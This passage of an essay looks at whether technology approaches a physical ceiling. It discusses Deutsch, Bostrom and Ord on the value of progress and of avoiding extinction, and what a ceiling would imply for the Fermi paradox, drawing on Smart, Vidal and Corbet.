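A million years of testing improves on the first year's best design by 30 per cent if the distribution of design quality has a thin tail, but by a factor of a thousand if the tail is heavy. For inventions, Premise 5 seems to depend mainly on which kind of tail the distribution has, and physics doesn't determine that.

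Jones shows that an economy can grow exponentially even when the distribution of design quality has a thin tail, provided the number of designs drawn from it grows combinatorially. In the thin-tailed example, doubling quality requires squaring the number of designs tested. A civilisation at a computing ceiling can't keep squaring that number, so steady exponential improvement would have to end unless it found a way to skip most of the bad designs.

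In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that the space of possible designs is effectively infinite but still expects useful discoveries to become "astronomically slower". Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reprints the passage, in which he also predicts that designs for social, artistic and entertainment purposes will reach their limits a little later. The slowdown is a reasonable expectation if the distribution of design quality has a thin tail. Hanson gives no direct evidence for this in the passage, and a heavy tail would allow large improvements for much longer.

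### Whether knowledge runs out

Deutsch makes the best-known case for endless progress in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid if they have the right knowledge. He also argues that every explanation contains errors and every solution creates new problems, so there is always something important left to learn. In his view, people will always be at the beginning of an infinite process.

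People who expected science to be nearly finished have been wrong before, which supports him. The physicist Albert Michelson suggested in 1894 that physicists had firmly established most of the great underlying principles of their subject, but relativity and quantum mechanics followed within about thirty years. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, makes a similar argument about technology: some areas of innovation slow down, but people keep discovering new ones. This is good evidence against declaring the end of progress today. But it comes from a few centuries in which computing and research effort were growing, so it is weaker evidence about a civilisation that can increase neither.

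The obvious objection to Deutsch is finite memory, which also counted against Dyson's scheme for endless thought. Bostrom observes that any closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself.

This reply is weaker in practice than it sounds, because even a small computer would run out of energy long before it ran out of new states. A memory of 500 bits has about 3 × 10^150 states, more than the 4 × 10^128 operations that Krauss and Starkman's budget would allow with one error per 10^10 operations. Deutsch has also suggested that a civilisation might harness dark energy to keep creating knowledge for ever, though more and more slowly. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and it would not work if dark energy is a cosmological constant.

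The new states might not differ in any way that matters. Bostrom notes that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life in a world that has solved its practical problems, he considers whether such a world would run out of interesting things to discover. There may be only a limited number of truths as fundamental as relativity or evolution by natural selection. Once someone has found them, the remaining discoveries would be more numerous, more detailed and less profound.

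Deutsch and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether important problems could run out. Physics seems to support Bostrom best, because if there is a final set of basic laws, people can discover it only once. Mathematics fits Deutsch's view better, since Gödel's work implies that no fixed set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic. But an endless supply of unproved theorems doesn't guarantee an endless supply of deep ones. I think that Bostrom is probably right about basic physics and that the question is open for most other subjects.

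### Machines, art and institutions

A civilisation could reach the limit of what its machines can do and still change a great deal in other ways. Hutter imagines a society of simulated minds with a fixed amount of computing. They could not build faster computers, and if they knew the program that ran their world, they would have no new physics to discover in it. They would still produce inventions, fashions, interests and art. Copying and modifying minds would be easy, so he expects life to become much more varied. He describes most of this as change and doesn't claim it would make anyone more intelligent.

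Whether a new kind of music counts as progress depends on whether people value novelty or only improvement by some fixed standard. If they value novelty, a constant amount of computing can supply it at a constant rate, and the thousandth style need not be worth less than the tenth. If they want each work to be better than the last, they face the same problem as engineers searching for better designs. The encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* reports that he distinguishes how interesting a future is to look at from how good it is to live in. By this distinction, a long plateau might be dull to look at but excellent to live in.

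Institutions are partly technology in Bostrom's broad sense. There may be a best way to run an auction or count votes for a given purpose, and a civilisation could find it. But people would still have to agree on the purpose. Bostrom stresses that obtaining a capability doesn't determine whether or how anyone uses it. Two civilisations with identical technology could differ as much as a democracy and a dictatorship, and either could turn into the other. Hutter likewise expects that his society with fixed computing might go through sudden transitions or collapse. A society's politics could therefore still change quickly after its computers had reached the physical limits.

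## What a ceiling would mean for long-term priorities and for older civilisations

A ceiling on technology might change what a civilisation should do first. If it will spend most of its history at the ceiling, getting there a little sooner seems less important than getting there at all. A ceiling might also change what astronomers should expect of civilisations much older than ours, since a million extra years would bring them more resources but few better techniques.

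### Moving the whole curve earlier

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of quality of life over time. If a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead of schedule, the curve shifts a year to the left. Because the curve mostly rises, life in later years is then generally better than it would have been. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the advance depends on whether that end also comes a year earlier.

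Suppose only five years remain, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, where 4 is the ceiling. The total is 14. If humanity jumps ahead by a year and the end date stays the same, the values become 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 17. If the end also comes a year earlier, only 2, 3, 4 and 4 remain, and the total falls to 13 because humanity has lost the first year's value and gained nothing.

The end date stays fixed if the cause is external, such as an asteroid or the death of the Sun, but progress itself could bring it closer, for example through a dangerous invention or by using up resources too soon. Ord doesn't try to judge which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. A finite supply of energy could fit either case. A civilisation living on stored fuel runs out a year sooner if it starts a year sooner, but one living on starlight doesn't, because light that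 nobody collects is lost anyway.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares this shift with other changes. Here the height of the curve is the total value of humanity at each moment, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. He gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. If v₀ is the value per year now, v₁ is the value per year at the end and d is the number of years gained, the shift is worth about (v₁ − v₀)d if the end date stays fixed and −v₀d if it moves with the curve.

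The table applies his formulas to a future with a long plateau. Value starts at 1 per year, rises steadily to 100 over a thousand years and stays there until the millionth year, for a total of about 100 million.

| Change | Effect on total value |
|---|---|
| Everything a year earlier, end date fixed | +99 |
| Everything a year earlier, end date moves too | −1 |
| Progress 1 per cent faster throughout, end date fixed | +490 |
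| Progress 1 per cent faster throughout, end date moves too | −990,000 |
| One more year at the ceiling | +100 |
| Ceiling 1 per cent higher | +1,000,000 |
| Chance of surviving the near future one percentage point higher | +1,000,000 on average |

The gain of 99 comes entirely during the climb, because the two versions of history are identical once both have reached the ceiling. So the gain is the same whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion, but the benefit of a higher ceiling or a better chance of survival grows with the length of the plateau.

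Without a ceiling, hurrying could matter far more. If value grew by 1 per cent a year until a fixed end date, starting a year earlier would raise the value of every later year, and so of the entire future, by 1 per cent. If value grew with the cube of time, as resources might during an expansion through space, starting a year earlier would add about four millionths to the total value over a million years. With the plateau in the table, it adds one millionth.

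A ceiling also affects which achievements make a permanent difference. Ord points out that a discovery doesn't permanently improve the future if someone else would have made it later. People invented farming independently in at least five places, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. If every surviving civilisation reaches the same technological ceiling, the same is true of most inventions. Preventing an irreversible loss, such as the extinction of a species, still makes a permanent difference.

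Real progress would not move everything forward equally. For example, faster work on asteroid defence could lengthen humanity's future, though Ord notes that natural extinction risks are small and that progress seems to have created larger ones. He is more hopeful about making some kinds of progress before others, such as improving institutions before developing more powerful weapons.

### Delay compared with extinction

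In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. Our local supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars, and he cites an estimate that the resources of each could support 10^42 operations per second. If a human brain requires 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each second of delay therefore loses about 10^29 potential lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

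These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible technological development, but Bostrom draws the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by years or decades. Extinction would lose the whole future. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckons that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he meant the cost of delay.)

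The height of the ceiling hardly affects the comparison between delay and extinction. Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second is about 100,000 times lower than the number of bits the Sun's output could erase each second at 300 K, but using the higher figure would multiply both losses by the same factor.

The comparison depends on value not growing exponentially for very long. If value grew by 1 per cent a year until a fixed end, one year of delay would lose about as much value as adding one percentage point of extinction risk. Hanson's calculation about the number of atoms in the galaxy makes such growth very hard to believe over millions of years, so a limit on resources supports Bostrom's conclusion.

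It also matters how hard each change is to achieve. Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take about as much effort as everyone alive working for a year. If humanity has a million-year future, the benefit would roughly equal that of a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers, which seems much easier to achieve.

The ethical assumptions are more open to dispute. Bostrom adds up the value of lives, including those of people who might never exist. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive has a stronger reason to hurry, because new medicine might save them from dying of old age. Bostrom accepts that such a person must weigh speed against safety, while someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should always choose safety.

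### When early choices set the ceiling

Early choices matter much more if the ceiling is an effective one that they help set. Suppose the civilisation in the table gets stuck at a value of 50 per year instead of 100. It loses about 50 million, as much as from half a million years of delay. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes this kind of outcome, since it covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

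The loss is this large only if the civilisation never escapes. If it spends 10,000 years at 50 and then rises to 100, it loses about 500,000, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Under Bostrom's completion conjecture, most technological stalls would end eventually, provided research continues. In that case, a bad choice of computer design is unlikely to do lasting damage, but a regime that permanently stopped research could.

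The value a civilisation creates can also have a lower ceiling than its technology, because it may use its machines badly. Ord suggests that if a civilisation's values become fixed at some stage, improving them beforehand could affect millions of years. Nobody knows whether values can become fixed for that long. If they can, a civilisation that hurries towards the technological ceiling might have less time to improve its values first.

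### What an older civilisation would have more of

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the extraterrestrials were. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) explains that even modest assumptions about how well extraterrestrials can travel or communicate suggest that we should see signs of them, but we do not.

The argument for a ceiling implies that two old civilisations would have similar machines, even if one was far older. If civilisations typically take 5,000 years to approach the limits and last a million years, they spend 99.5 per cent of their existence near them. This conflicts with the common assumption that a civilisation millions of years older than ours would have unimaginable technology.

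Ćirković and Radujkov estimate how many bits a civilisation could process, whether it is extraterrestrial or descended from us. In their estimate, the total is proportional to the mass of the planetary systems the civilisation controls and to the fraction of the mass-energy it can extract. Better technology raises only that fraction, which cannot exceed 1. A civilisation that already extracts half the energy could at most double its total through better methods, but it could increase the total a thousandfold by acquiring a thousand times as many systems.

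Parity in energy efficiency is easier to defend than parity in technology generally. A civilisation that had mastered reversible computing, which the estimate leaves out, might perform far more operations with the same energy than one that never moved beyond conventional chips. One civilisation might also have found a rare and valuable design that another never tried.

Old civilisations could be on a par with one another and still be far ahead of us. Humanity is many orders of magnitude below the limits for ordinary computers around one star, so meeting any old civilisation could be a shock, even if it made little difference which one we met.

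In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, Vinn (2026) questions whether advanced minds would have technology at all, since a being with unlimited memory and processing capacity wouldn't need it. But physics rules out unlimited memory in a finite region, and a being that came close to Vinn's ideal would still need matter and energy. Its waste heat might be visible even if it built nothing we would recognise as a machine.

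### Smart's inward turn

The futurist John Smart argues in *The transcension hypothesis* that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", building smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they reach something like a black hole and disappear from view. Genetically identical twins differ in many unpredictable ways but go through the same main stages of biological development, and Smart thinks civilisations might too. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he still describes advanced intelligence as possibly "developmentally-fated" to turn inward.

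Physics gives the idea some support, because signals cross a small computer quickly, so a mind that wants to solve serial problems fast has a reason to be compact. However, by Lloyd's formulas, compressing a computer reduces its memory without raising its maximum number of operations per second. A civilisation that wants more total computing, or more minds, needs more matter, so it has a reason to expand.

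Very large black holes would not be fast computers. A black hole with the mass of the Sun could perform about 10^81 operations per second on about 10^77 bits, so each bit would flip only about 7,000 times per second, about seven times as fast as a neuron. Its memory might still make it attractive, but a civilisation looking for speed would do better with small machines.

The comparison with twins is weak evidence. Biologists know that twins develop alike because they have observed many pairs and understand how genes work. Nobody has observed a second technological civilisation, and Smart's analogy gives no reason why one with different goals would have to follow the same path.

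### Vidal's black holes

The philosopher Clément Vidal agrees that black holes would attract advanced civilisations but thinks some of them might be visible. *Black Holes* (Vidal, 2011) combines two scales of development. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they use, with Type II using as much as a star produces. The cosmologist John Barrow's scale ranks them by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects a metre across to the structure of space-time at 10^-35 metres. Barrow's scale has a ceiling because existing physics gives no clear meaning to smaller distances.

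Vidal suggests several uses for a black hole, including as an energy source, a waste dump and a lens for a giant telescope. He also cites Lloyd's "ultimate computer", which he describes as a black hole. But compressing a computer into a black hole adds no operations per second, so Lloyd's figures give a weaker reason to build one than Vidal implies.

Vidal concedes that if only efficiency mattered, civilisations would use tiny black holes that we could never detect. But he argues that humanity has become more efficient while using more and more energy, so an advanced civilisation might do both. It could feed a star's gas into a black hole, which releases up to about 50 times as much energy as nuclear fusion. Astronomers already knew of 18 systems in which a black hole was drawing gas from a companion star, and Vidal proposed that some of these might be civilisations.

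Vidal suggests looking for signs that something regulates the flow of gas. A black hole lighter than three Suns might also point to an artificial origin, although a merger of two neutron stars could produce one naturally. The main difficulty is that gas also falls into black holes naturally. Vidal compares such a system to a waterfall, which forms naturally but can drive turbines. The comparison is fair as a point about what is possible, but the flow of gas alone is not evidence that anyone is using it.

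In *The Beginning and the End*, his later book on the subject, Vidal calls a speculation scientific only if there are strong reasons to expect future observations to support or refute it. His proposal would come closer to this standard if he could say what kind of regulation nature could not produce.

### Corbet's modest plateau

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) puts the ceiling much lower. He proposes a "mundane" universe in which technology levels off somewhat above ours, far short of using a whole star's energy, and the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at this level. These civilisations would be unable to build huge structures around stars, or would see no reason to, and running powerful beacons for millions of years would take too many resources.

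He points to signs that progress is already slowing. One study found that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive. The growth of the fastest supercomputers has also flattened, and Americans use less energy per person than in 1979. He also doubts that solving the remaining puzzles of physics, such as dark matter, would transform technology as electricity did.

This is thin evidence for a permanent limit. It covers only a few decades on one planet. Energy use there has continued to rise, AI computing power is growing rapidly, and past plateaus have ended. The known laws of physics allow much more than Corbet's ceiling, so his argument works only if some practical limit stops every civilisation at about the same low level.

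Corbet also has to explain why robotic probes haven't filled the galaxy, because even technology close to ours might reach the nearest stars. He suggests that explorers eventually stop, partly from boredom, because each new civilisation looks much like the last, and partly from fear that self-replicating probes might become dangerous. He illustrates this with 100,000 civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy and probes that advance at a thousandth of the speed of light. An explorer that gives up after meeting 100 civilisations has explored for about 1.85 million years, reached out to roughly 1,800 light years, and covered about 0.1 per cent of the galaxy.

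The inputs are largely guesses. Corbet gets 100,000 civilisations by taking a rough midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between one civilisation and one for almost every suitable star. He chooses the boredom threshold of 100 arbitrarily. With 10,000 civilisations instead, exploration would take about 5.7 million years.

If Corbet's proposal is right, astronomers should find no beacons, no alien objects in the solar system and no Dyson spheres, which are swarms of collectors that capture a star's light and give off its energy as infrared heat. One search in 2024 reported 54 candidate Dyson spheres and another reported seven, but none has been confirmed. Corbet expects radio telescopes to pick up ordinary leakage from another civilisation within the next generation or two of instruments. The discovery might disappoint us, because that civilisation's technology would be only modestly better than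 ours.

Garrett (2025) thinks the traces of advanced civilisations may lie beyond our present technology and ways of thinking, so he wants to use AI to look for anomalies that nobody has specified in advance. The case for this approach is stronger if the ceiling is high, whereas a ceiling as low as Corbet's would make it sensible to search for familiar signals.

### One exception is enough

Smart's and Corbet's explanations both require almost every civilisation to behave alike. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues against such explanations in general, because even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining one per cent would leave the silence unexplained. One per cent of Corbet's 100,000 civilisations would be a thousand exceptions. A single civilisation that kept sending probes at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years,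 roughly a hundredth of the galaxy's age. Smart allows for rare civilisations that fail to turn inward, but they would have to be rarer than one in 100,000. Vidal's proposal avoids this problem because he expects some civilisations to be visible.

A limit set by physics would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics, as Corbet points out about his proposed ceiling. If the limit made travel between stars impossible, it would explain the silence from other civilisations. But Corbet accepts that such travel may be feasible, so his explanation still depends on what civilisations want. Limits on computing don't explain the silence either, because a probe needs far less computing than a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle provide.

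The silence may not need a special explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that, after properly accounting for scientific uncertainty, it is not unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. Corbet resists this conclusion because it would make humanity exceptional, but any civilisation that is alone in its galaxy will observe the same silence, however common or rare civilisations are overall. The silence is therefore poor evidence for a technological ceiling, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how high a ceiling might be.
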